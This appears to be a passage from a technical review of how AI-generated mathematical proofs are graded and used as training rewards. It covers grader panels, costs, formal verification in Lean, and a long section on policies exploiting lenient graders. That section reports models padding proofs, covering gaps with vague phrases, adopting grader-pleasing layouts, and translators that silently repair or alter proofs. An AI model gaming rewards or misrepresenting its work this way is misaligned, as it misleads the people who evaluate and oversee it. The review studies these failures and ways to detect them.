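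The strict panel works well for choosing a final proof in a search but can still be a poor training reward. In a search, a false acceptance ends work on a problem, while a correct proof that the panel rejects usually stays among the candidates. In training, a rejected proof has no later chance to be rewarded. If a group contains four correct proofs and the panel rejects each independently with a probability of 81%, then under an all-or-nothing reward, none of the four would be rewarded 44% of the time. The audited proofs were unusually hard to judge, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary training.

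Giving more weight to low scores did not help the search either. In a separate experiment, Moshkov and colleagues ranked proofs by how few zeros they had received instead of by their mean score. After ten rounds of refinement, the search had found an accepted proof for 44 of 51 problems with either ranking.

### Making errors less alike

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to vary a grader, but it may change little. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models together were still worth only about 2.2 independent votes with new wording, a different order of labels and more random sampling. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. However, the models were answering the same question under all these prompts. Naik and colleagues developed 12 prompts for grading proofs, each designed to find a different kind of fault, and together these caught many errors that the strictest single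 prompt had missed.

Huang and colleagues instead changed which part of the proof the model examines. In their progressive method, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half and then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. This takes at most seven checks. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the method reduced GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%.

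They also used the progressive method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 out of 42 without checks and 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof in each round. With the progressive method, it scored 22 while using a quarter fewer tokens. Each score comes from one set of six proofs, so the differences may partly be luck.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will catch each other's errors. In each of Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies; one pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. NVIDIA's two specialists caught many of each other's errors although they came from the same original model. How a grader is trained may matter more than which company made it.

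Combining grades from different models can still make a numerical score more accurate. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared automatic scores with human scores for 90 proofs. A single grading by a small Nemotron model was too unreliable to use, and averaging five gradings was much more reliable. The correlation with the human scores exceeded 0.8 only when the average also included grades from two versions of Gemini. Such an average can still hide an error if the graders accept the same incorrect proof.

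A reference solution gives the grader information it might lack, but the grader can still fail to use it, as GPT-5 did when it accepted seven flawed proofs. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) instead estimates when judges are likely to be wrong together and checks those acceptances against evidence. An expert or a formal verifier could similarly check proofs that graders are likely to have wrongly accepted.

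People also make mistakes, though perhaps different ones. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that experts had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. They found critical errors in nine and minor errors in nine, and judged GPT-5's objections to the other two unfounded. For a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. Human spot checks are therefore most useful if the expert also sees the errors that a strong grader reports.

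### The cost of grading every attempt

A search needs many gradings only for a few important problems, but training needs them for every attempt. One batch in NVIDIA's training contained 2,048 proofs, so grading each one 16 times would take 32,768 responses. At the prices Grayzel paid in May 2026, this would cost about $52 with GPT-OSS-120B and $5,300 with Claude Opus 4.7. Grading each proof once with Claude would still cost about $330, more than six times as much as 16 gradings of each with GPT-OSS-120B. These costs would be higher for long proofs.

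NVIDIA used 16 nodes (groups of processors) to run the graders during training, compared with 128 to write proofs and 128 to update the model. If the number of gradings per proof rose sixteenfold, the graders would need about 256 nodes, as many as the rest of the training run.

When a proof must pass all 16 checks, the grader can stop at the first rejection. If a flawed proof passes each independent check 30% of the time, it needs only 1.4 checks on average, while a correct proof that passes each check 97% of the time needs about 13. This saves the most computation early in training, when most proofs are flawed. However, running checks one after another takes longer than running them in parallel, and a flawed proof still goes through all 16 if no check can detect its flaw.

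Grading every proof fewer times is riskier. Moshkov and colleagues tested a filter that graded each proof 3 times instead of 64 and kept the best 32 proofs for revision. They applied it to problems where the full search had produced an accepted proof by revising an early attempt. In 44% of these cases, the filter discarded that attempt. Experts later graded 14 of the accepted proofs that the filter would have prevented and found 13 fully correct.

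## How proof writers exploit lenient graders

A policy can exploit its grader without intending to. It writes many proofs, the grader passes some flawed ones, and the update makes similar proofs more likely. Over hundreds of updates, a rare error can become common while the reward keeps rising. The Chinese company MiniMax has documented such a case in proof training, and experiments on other tasks help show when it happens.

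### How a flaw spreads

GRPO compares each attempt with the policy's other attempts at the same problem. Training therefore reinforces a flaw if the policy sometimes produces it and the grader accepts proofs containing it more often than it accepts the policy's average attempt at that problem.

Let p be the share of correct proofs among the attempts. The grader accepts a share a of the correct proofs and a share b of the flawed ones. If an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are:

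correct proofs: (1 − p)(a − b)

flawed proofs: −p(a − b)

Training favors correct proofs on average whenever the grader accepts them more often than flawed ones. The difference between these two acceptance rates is called Youden's J. Random grading errors shrink J, which slows the policy's progress but doesn't reverse it. If J is negative, training makes the policy worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, applies this idea to an experiment with rubrics. Negating the rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less harm.

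But b is an average over all flaws, and a grader may accept one kind of flaw far more often than the rest. Suppose 2% of attempts at a hard problem are correct, 8% assert the central lemma without proving it, and 90% fail in other ways.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Accepted | Average advantage before scaling | Advantage × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 90% | +0.82 | +0.016 |
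| Central lemma asserted | 8% | 50% | +0.42 | +0.034 |
| Other failures | 90% | 2% | −0.06 | −0.050 |

The asserted lemma receives about twice as much total reinforcement as the correct proof because the policy writes it four times as often, even though this grader rejects 94% of the flawed proofs, which would be an excellent test result. The lemma keeps becoming more frequent until the average acceptance rate passes 50%, which can happen only if correct proofs become common. If the policy can't find a correct proof, asserting the lemma remains its best way to earn a reward. Asserting lemmas probably also spreads to other problems more easily than a correct idea does, since most ideas solve only a few problems.

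Training can't reinforce a flaw that the policy never writes, even if the grader would readily accept it. In 300 batches of 1,024 proofs, a flaw that initially occurs in one proof in 10,000 would appear about 30 times, while one that occurs in one proof in 100 million would probably never appear.

### Why hard problems are most exposed

With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 attempts, of which the grader accepts k, the advantage of an accepted proof is √((16 − k)/k).

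| Accepted attempts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If only one proof of a hard problem is accepted and it is false, that proof has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and receives all the positive reinforcement. If eight proofs are accepted and only one is false, each has an advantage of 1, so the seven correct proofs together outweigh the false one.

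Groups in which the only accepted proofs are flawed can be common. If all 16 attempts are flawed and the grader accepts each with an independent probability of 10%, at least one passes in 81% of groups. Even at 1%, at least one passes in 15% of groups. Over many updates, the effects of these accepted flaws add up if the flaws share a feature, such as a lemma asserted without proof, and partly cancel if they have nothing in common.

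Partial credit doesn't remove the danger. Suppose one attempt earns a single undeserved point out of 7 for stating a lemma, and the other 15 attempts earn nothing. The first attempt's advantage is again √15, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

Removing problems that the policy cannot solve should help, but a lenient grader makes them harder to identify. In QED-Nano, which trained a small proof writer on marking schemes, the researchers dropped problems when the training grader judged none of 128 attempts successful. If that grader passed just 1% of flawed proofs at random, about 72% of the unsolvable problems would have at least one passing attempt and stay in the training set.

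### The M2 training run

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a long proof-training run that MiniMax carried out with its M2 generation of models. One grader scored every proof against a rubric. The training metrics looked healthy for the first several hundred steps, but when the researchers examined the proofs more closely they found four patterns:

- The proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the hidden reasoning before them grew even faster. Longer proofs can match more of a rubric's keywords and make gaps harder to notice.
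- Most proofs adopted the same layout, with numbered step headings, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block, even where it made no mathematical sense.
- Phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hardest parts of the argument, while the surrounding text was correct.
- The policy picked up wording and formats that this particular grader favoured, along with kinds of error that it tended to forgive.

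MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a company article about the same work, also reports that the share of proofs opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. More importantly, the share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 from a separate scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

The disagreement between scorers is better evidence of exploitation than the proofs' length and layout. A longer proof may be more complete, and DeepSeek-R1's responses grew longer during training even with an exact answer check. Chen and colleagues also took 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 that had received full marks and gave them to a second judge, along with the same reference solutions and rubrics. The second judge rated 17% correct, 50% partially correct and 33% incorrect. Its average score was 0.55, compared with 0.99 in training.

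### Four proofs with full marks

Chen and colleagues print excerpts from four of these proofs, one for each pattern. In one, the task was to determine whether tiles of a certain shape could cover a floor evenly, but the figure showing the shape was missing. The policy's proof takes the shape to be a 2 × 2 square, includes a claim to have ruled out the others, and solves the problem for the square. No policy could reliably solve the intended problem from that text, so almost any reward for it would be undeserved.

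Another proof concerned a game on a grid in which one player moves a token towards the edge and the other removes edge points to stop it. The proof estimated the token's position as if it always headed straight for one side. The main difficulty of the problem is that the first player can choose the token's path according to which edge points remain, and the proof never dealt with this.

The remaining two proofs are also invalid, but the second judge made mathematical errors in rejecting them. One is for Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which is to determine whether certain moves, starting with one coin in each of six boxes, can produce a particular huge number of coins in the last box. The policy gave the official answer, yes, but asserted the key step without proof. The judge's answer was no, on the grounds that a weighted sum of the coins never changes modulo 2011. But the first move can change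 that sum from 63 to 66.

The other proof concerns whole numbers that cannot be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with x and y greater than 1. The policy claimed that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written this way. The judge offered 9 as a counterexample, with x = 5 and y = 2, but those values give 8, and 9 cannot be written in this form. The claim is still false, because x = 26 and y = 2 give 225, the square of 15.

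The paper repeats both of the judge's errors as if they were correct. The second judge was presumably a language model, since the researchers prompted it. It was right to reject the proofs but gave some invented reasons, a fault that DeepSeek's meta-verification was designed to catch. The judge may also have rejected sound proofs, so more than 17% of the 30 proofs could be correct. Even with a perfect judge, five correct proofs in a random sample of 30 would be compatible with an overall rate of about 7% to 34%. The overall finding is still credible, since all four printed proofs had received full marks despite serious gaps.

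### A grader built to reject

For its next generation, M3, MiniMax replaced the single grader with a sequence of checks:

1. Fixed rules give 0 to empty, repetitive, unfinished or overlong responses.
2. A language model rewrites the proof in a standard format, removing stock openings, step headings and verification sections.
3. Three judges score the result in parallel. Two use a rubric and one searches for errors without a rubric. Between them they use more than one underlying model.
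4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

If the judges give a proof 7, 7 and 2, it earns 2, while an average would give it more than 5. Chen and colleagues accept that this rejects more good proofs, because they consider false acceptances more harmful in training. On a hard problem, however, a rejected good proof may be the only correct attempt. The rewriting in the second stage is also risky, because a model may repair or damage a proof's mathematics while tidying it, without anyone noticing.

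The researchers also skipped every group whose scores were almost equal, since small differences are likely to be noise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 15 of the 16 attempts in a group score 0. If the remaining attempt gets one undeserved point out of 7, the standard deviation is 0.035, and a suitable threshold would exclude the group. If that attempt is a false proof that gets full marks, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the group would probably be kept.

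M3 scored 67.4% on IMO-ProofBench without search, compared with 90.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A search that wrote, graded and revised many proofs raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Nine of the twelve final proofs received full marks in the search's grading, and an expert review found all nine complete and correct.

Even one of those nine proofs contains a false sentence. The proof for Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO states that any three collinear points in a small triangular grid lie on one particular side, but all three sides contain three points. The argument still holds because the other two sides are ruled out for the same reason.

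The contest results show that the finished system can select correct proofs, but not how much the new training grader contributed, because MiniMax also changed the model, added separate training in verifying and repairing proofs, and reports no M3 run with the old grader. Style also still influenced part of the search. For Problem 2 of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the search found a proof worth 6 points but submitted one worth 2 because, according to the paper, the model that made the final comparison preferred its style.

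MiniMax says that grading with the stricter reward noticeably slowed training, and Chen and colleagues put the grading time at seconds to tens of seconds per proof. The stricter reward also seems to have changed how the model writes. On three fairly routine IMO problems, M3's proofs were correct but relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the simpler underlying ideas. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward favouring the argument that is hardest to fault.

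### QED-Nano's manual review

Qu and colleagues also checked QED-Nano for reward hacking in the manual review mentioned earlier and found no clear evidence of it. In that review, a team member mostly agreed with the automatic grades, which were slightly generous.

The evaluator and the automatic grader differed substantially only on Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a geometry problem. QED-Nano had attempted it with a long calculation during a search, and the evaluator judged the proof incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues do not consider the calculation deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried similar ones.

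But a flaw can spread without deliberate deception, and other models may have learned to calculate for the same reason. QED-Nano strongly preferred calculation in geometry, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and MiniMax's M3 also used coordinates on this problem. Calculation is a legitimate method and may suit models that struggle to find a geometric idea. But it also produces long proofs in which one wrong sign is hard to find, so a lenient grader would reward these proofs more often than it should.

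Another limitation of the review is that the evaluator compared judgements with Gemini 3 Pro, but the training rewards came from GPT-OSS-20B. If a proof had exploited GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini had marked it down, the evaluator would have agreed with Gemini, and the review would not have revealed the exploit. The review is therefore evidence that the reported benchmark scores are roughly right, but weaker evidence about what happened during training.

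QED-Nano and M2 both used a single grader with a rubric, so that setup alone does not explain why only the M2 run showed clear exploitation. QED-Nano used a strict prompt and detailed marking schemes with explicit deductions, and its team removed problems that depended on images, which may account for the difference. The M2 run may also have gone on for longer, or GPT-OSS-20B might look worse if someone rechecked the training proofs to which it gave full marks.

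### Weak and strong graders on medical and science questions

The experiments in this part and the next are useful because the researchers could compare the training reward with a better measure of quality throughout a run, although none of the experiments trained models on written proofs.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, each graded against its own list of criteria. They checked the graders against a panel of three leading models from different companies. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, while the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

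Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that a policy had just begun to satisfy according to its training grader. They then measured the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

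With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the main 7-billion-parameter policy. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

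Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of wrongly awarded credit into three almost equally common types, each with a close equivalent in proofs. In the first, the grader credits a requirement with several parts when the response meets only some of them, as when a proof of "if and only if" covers one direction. In the second, the grader treats an unstated claim as stated, as when it fills a gap in a proof. In the third, it accepts something related to what the criterion demands, such as a lemma on the right topic that is too weak. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

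A strong grader also can't make up for a poor rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even when training used the strong grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A marking scheme that awards points for statements but doesn't deduct any for false ones could have the same effect on proofs.

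### When the true reward is known

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. To explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, a model cites the features that decided the case, such as the user's role. The true reward falls if the model misses a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

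One of their deliberately faulty graders checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features decide a case and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The faulty grader gives full marks, while the true score, before any other penalties, is about 0.55. The model learned to exploit this during training. The faulty grader's average score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact reward, the true score rose to an average of 0.871. The padding resembles that in the M2 run, where extra text could cover more of the rubric without a penalty.

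Other faulty graders had different effects. A grader that checked only the final decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. Random grading errors weakened learning. A language-model judge did no measurable harm, probably because it mainly had to identify the features in an explanation, which is much easier than checking a proof.

The loss from the grader that ignored padding was positive in all ten repeat runs and clearly larger than chance in seven, though its size varied. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school-level word problems in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. That result means a grader can be too strict, but it is consistent with the concern about lenient graders, because random acceptances don't favour any particular flaw.

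Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school-level word problems using the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answer. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers at the start and about 93% at the end. Zhou could measure this only because the word problems had an answer key hidden from the judge, and written proofs have no such key.

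### Stronger and stricter graders

The medical and science experiments support using a stronger grader, but show that it still makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports less encouraging results, mainly from creative writing. Policies exploited judges of every size when the judges did not reason before answering. With reasoning judges, the policy won 89.6% of its comparisons, but its exploitation was harder to detect because it had learned to produce outputs that the stronger model used to measure true quality also overrated.

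A stricter grading prompt requires fewer resources. Mahdavi and colleagues tested several prompts with Qwen3-30B on VerProofBench, one of their sets of graded proofs.

| Grader | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted per 100 correct proofs in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 33.4% | 86.6% | 173 |
| Strict prompt | 75.8% | 55.8% | 18 |
| Open Proof Corpus prompt | 39.2% | 91.1% | 142 |
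| The same prompt with a rubric | 60.8% | 84.7% | 55 |
| The same, after training on human verdicts | 75.8% | 76.2% | 24 |

The strict prompt led to about 90% fewer false acceptances than the general one, but it rejected 44% of correct proofs. Combining a rubric with training on human verdicts reduced false acceptances nearly as much and accepted many more correct proofs, but this requires a rubric for every problem and a large set of human grades.

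Qu and colleagues suggest increasing the penalties gradually during training, so that an early policy gets some reward for imperfect proofs and faces a stricter standard as it improves. They have not yet tested this.

### Retraining the verifier

DeepSeek retrains its verifier between rounds, which can turn a flaw that has recently become common into a training example, but only if the verifier sometimes finds the flaw. Otherwise, the researchers need human labels or a different grader.

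MiniMax kept its grader fixed throughout the M3 run. The company says it did not follow DeepSeek's method because its models could not yet verify proofs reliably enough. Instead, it used the grader's output to train M3 to verify and repair proofs. This made good use of expensive judgements, but M3 could learn to miss the same errors that the grader consistently missed.

No published experiment seems to have compared fixed and retrained verifiers for training on written proofs. Besides requiring more computation, retraining the verifier may change the reward for the same proof, so researchers can't conclude from a rising score alone that the proofs have improved. They need a fixed set of graded proofs to compare one round with the next.

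### Held-out graders and human audits

A held-out grader scores samples of the policy's proofs but never contributes to the reward. MiniMax used one to measure the rise from 2.9% to 8.0% in the M2 run. The company now describes a dashboard with nine signals, including the gap between training and evaluation scores, proof length, repeated openings and vague phrases. Most of these are easy to measure, but a policy can write an invalid proof in any style, so only comparing grades addresses correctness directly.

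The held-out grader must catch errors that the training grader misses. Even a grader from another company may miss them, since models often share blind spots. A held-out grader can also report errors that aren't there, as the mathematical mistakes in the second judge's rejections show. And if researchers repeatedly use its scores to choose settings or decide when to stop training, they begin to select for its mistakes too.

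*Checking the Checkers* also reports that an AI agent audited training runs without seeing the judge and flagged all six that involved hacking. Such an agent is less useful in practice if it also flags many healthy runs.

Graders can be partly tested before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) measures how often a judge accepts worthless answers, using the same settings as the later training run. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their graders on explanations of known quality, and the results predicted which kind of failure training would produce but not how much damage it would do. The deceptive proofs of Ospanov and colleagues could be used to test proof graders in the same way, although all such tests cover only the flaws that somebody thought to include.

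People remain the most trusted check, and an audit doesn't have to be large. At the reported rates, a random sample of 200 proofs from the start of an M2-style run would contain about 6 with high scores and serious flaws, and a sample from later in the run would contain about 16. One person could grade 200 proofs in about two weeks at the pace of the Open Proof Corpus judges. Checking only proofs with full marks would find false acceptances faster but miss correct proofs that the grader rejects.

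### Stopping early

If exploitation grows during training, stopping in time preserves the real progress made before it takes over. The training reward doesn't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at or near the final step, even when the panel's scores had stopped improving much earlier.

The researchers therefore tested a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

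This signal could be attractive for proofs because it costs much less than regular expert grading. But a marking scheme often reveals the main idea of a solution, so a proof written with the scheme may seem improbable when the scheme is removed, simply because the problem is hard. The signal could therefore behave differently on olympiad problems, where nobody seems to have tested it.

Early stopping also keeps whatever the policy has already learned. In the medical run with the weak grader, 39% of the newly credited criteria had already been credited wrongly at the first measurement, long before the peak at step 200. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the later decline but kept those early errors.

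## How formal verification compares

Formal verification replaces the language-model grader with a program that follows fixed logical rules, so a policy gains nothing from a confident tone or a tidy layout. But someone must first write the problem and the proof in a formal language, and the program cannot detect every error made in that step.

### What Lean's kernel guarantees

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

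```lean
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The commands after "by" are called tactics. Lean starts with the statement as its goal. The "refine" tactic sets k to n, which leaves the goal n + n = 2 * n. The "omega" tactic, an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, then proves that equation. If "refine" had set k to n + 1 instead, the remaining goal would have been false and "omega" would have failed.

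Tactics can be long and complicated programs, but each has to produce a detailed proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks every inference in that proof. A bug in a tactic such as "omega" would therefore normally cause the kernel to reject the proof, rather than accept a false theorem.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which causes only a warning, or add the missing claim as a new axiom, but both are easy to check for. The kernel could also be faulty. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

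### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel does not compare the formal statement with the written problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. These two lines look like reasonable translations:

```lean
∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p
∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The lower line correctly states that for every n there is a number p that is greater than n and prime. The upper line has an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of "and", so it only requires a p that is prime if it is greater than n. p = 0 always works because 0 is never greater than n. Lean would accept this proof even though it contains no information about primes.

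Errors in formal statements are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) tested two models for autoformalisation, the machine translation of mathematics into a formal language, on a standard set of competition problems. An automated judge rated 97.5% of the Herald model's translations correct, while people rated 62.7% correct. For the Kimina model, people rated between 75.4% and 91.0% correct across six comparisons, while the automated judge always rated at least 98.4% correct.

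Statements that people formalise need checking too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised and reviewed 50 results from this leading journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the formalisations and found mistakes in 11. Another 7 of the published theorems were false as stated because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections to faulty formalisations by October 2026.

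The checks are also imperfect. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used 227 textbook statements, and its partly automated review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. Lean also showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

A prover can be rewarded for proving a faulty formal statement even if it didn't seek one out. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* points out that a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem, and that evaluations of formal provers may inadvertently count such proofs. In training, a trivial statement may do little harm, because every attempt passes and the group gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The danger is greater if the policy also translates the problem, because easier mistranslations then earn more reward and training would favour them.

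For example, González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, and described it as "verified without sorry". Another member of the Lean forum pointed to a line in the code labelled as a stub for the zeta function. Even a valid proof of a theorem about such a placeholder establishes nothing about the real function.

### Translations that repair the proof

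Lean could in principle grade written proofs if a language model translated each proof into Lean and Lean's kernel checked the translation. But the model may correct an error while translating, and the flawed original would then pass.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation instead, and the code compiled.

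*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' written steps into Lean, was usually faithful but was less reliable on incorrect steps, which a grader most needs to catch. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small error made the step impossible to express in Lean, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation, so the system revised it until it compiled, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

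Long proofs raise the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the announcement, came with a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives, and its proof uses a different series. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the argument for it differ.

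They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but a reader still needs to check the paper's own argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This worst-case result doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary proofs, so the measured error rates are more useful for judging a reward.

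### Rewarding proofs written in Lean

Translation is unnecessary if the policy writes its proofs in Lean. The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* adds a reward for each tactic. Lean's parser identifies the tactics, which avoids the disputes about where a step begins that arise with written proofs.

If the whole proof passes, every tactic in it gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, while the failing tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The reward then changes the advantage of the first token of each tactic, which usually names the command:

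first-token advantage = outcome advantage + tactic reward − share of attempts that passed

The other tokens receive only the outcome advantage, as in ordinary GRPO.

Suppose one of four attempts passes. In a failed attempt, the outcome advantage is −0.58. The first token of a sound tactic gets −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88, and the first token of a failing tactic gets −0.93. The difference is small, and training still pushes against the sound tactic. If all four attempts fail, the tactic rewards still provide a signal. Each tactic's first token gets −0.05 before the error and −0.1 from the error onwards, so training pushes against the failing tactics twice as hard.

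The researchers trained provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 samples. The table gives the share of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, solved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists of competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Pass or fail | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
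| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Compared with pass-or-fail training, combining the rewards raised the MiniF2F score by 1.3 points and left the ProofNet score unchanged. For a second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gains were 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. These gains are modest and may not carry over to stronger provers. Average proof length stayed stable, unlike in MiniMax's M2 run.

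Marking everything after the first error as failed can penalise sound steps in formal proofs, as it can in written ones. However, removing this rule lowered STP-Lean's scores to 58.2% and 18.3%. The researchers argue that a model generates each tactic based on the previous ones, so everything after an error builds on an invalid start.

### Comparing the two rewards

| | Language-model grader | Formal checker |
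|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Errors that the grader misses | Wrong statements, translations that repair the proof, and bugs in the checker |
| False rejection | Sound proofs that the grader misjudges | Sound arguments that fail to compile or exceed the time limit |
| Partial credit | Can reflect mathematical progress, but is error-prone | Can identify sound tactics, but not whether they help |
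| Coverage | Any mathematics that a model can read | Mathematics that someone can formalise |
| Main cost | Reading each proof, often several times | Writing the formal proof |
| Readability | Usually readable prose | Code, often very long |

When the formal statement is fixed and correct, a formal verifier almost never accepts a wrong proof, which removes the main route to the reward hacking seen with lenient graders. It can still reject correct reasoning, however. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read written proofs whose Lean versions had been part of their data collection. Of 47 proofs that they had labelled incorrect before filtering the data, Claude found no error in 20. A correct idea can also fail in Lean because the policy used the wrong command. Time limits cause further rejections. In the tactic-reward experiments, a 5-second limit gave the worst results because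 even fairly simple proofs often took longer, while a 15-second limit worked best overall.

Partial credit from Lean means something different from points on a marking scheme. Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may rearrange an equation without bringing the proof closer to completion.

Coverage is improving quickly. By 2 October 2026, the Axiom Prover had formalised proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals of Mathematics* results, and a system using GPT-5.6 Sol had formalised 34. People had already managed to formalise the statements of all 50 results, so the success rate for arbitrary research papers is probably lower.

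In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof by hand takes days or even weeks, even when Lean already has all the necessary concepts. Models now do much of this work, but long proofs still take a long time. According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models produced a written proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework for the forces between subatomic particles, on 9 September 2026 and finished formalising it on 16 October, more than five weeks later. A language model can grade a short olympiad proof for a fraction of a cent, so a formal reward is cheap only if the policy can write Lean well.

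The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog's author suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, where researchers have formalised few results. When the factor is large, the policy has more text to write and a person is less likely to learn anything from the proof.

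### Pseudo-formal proofs

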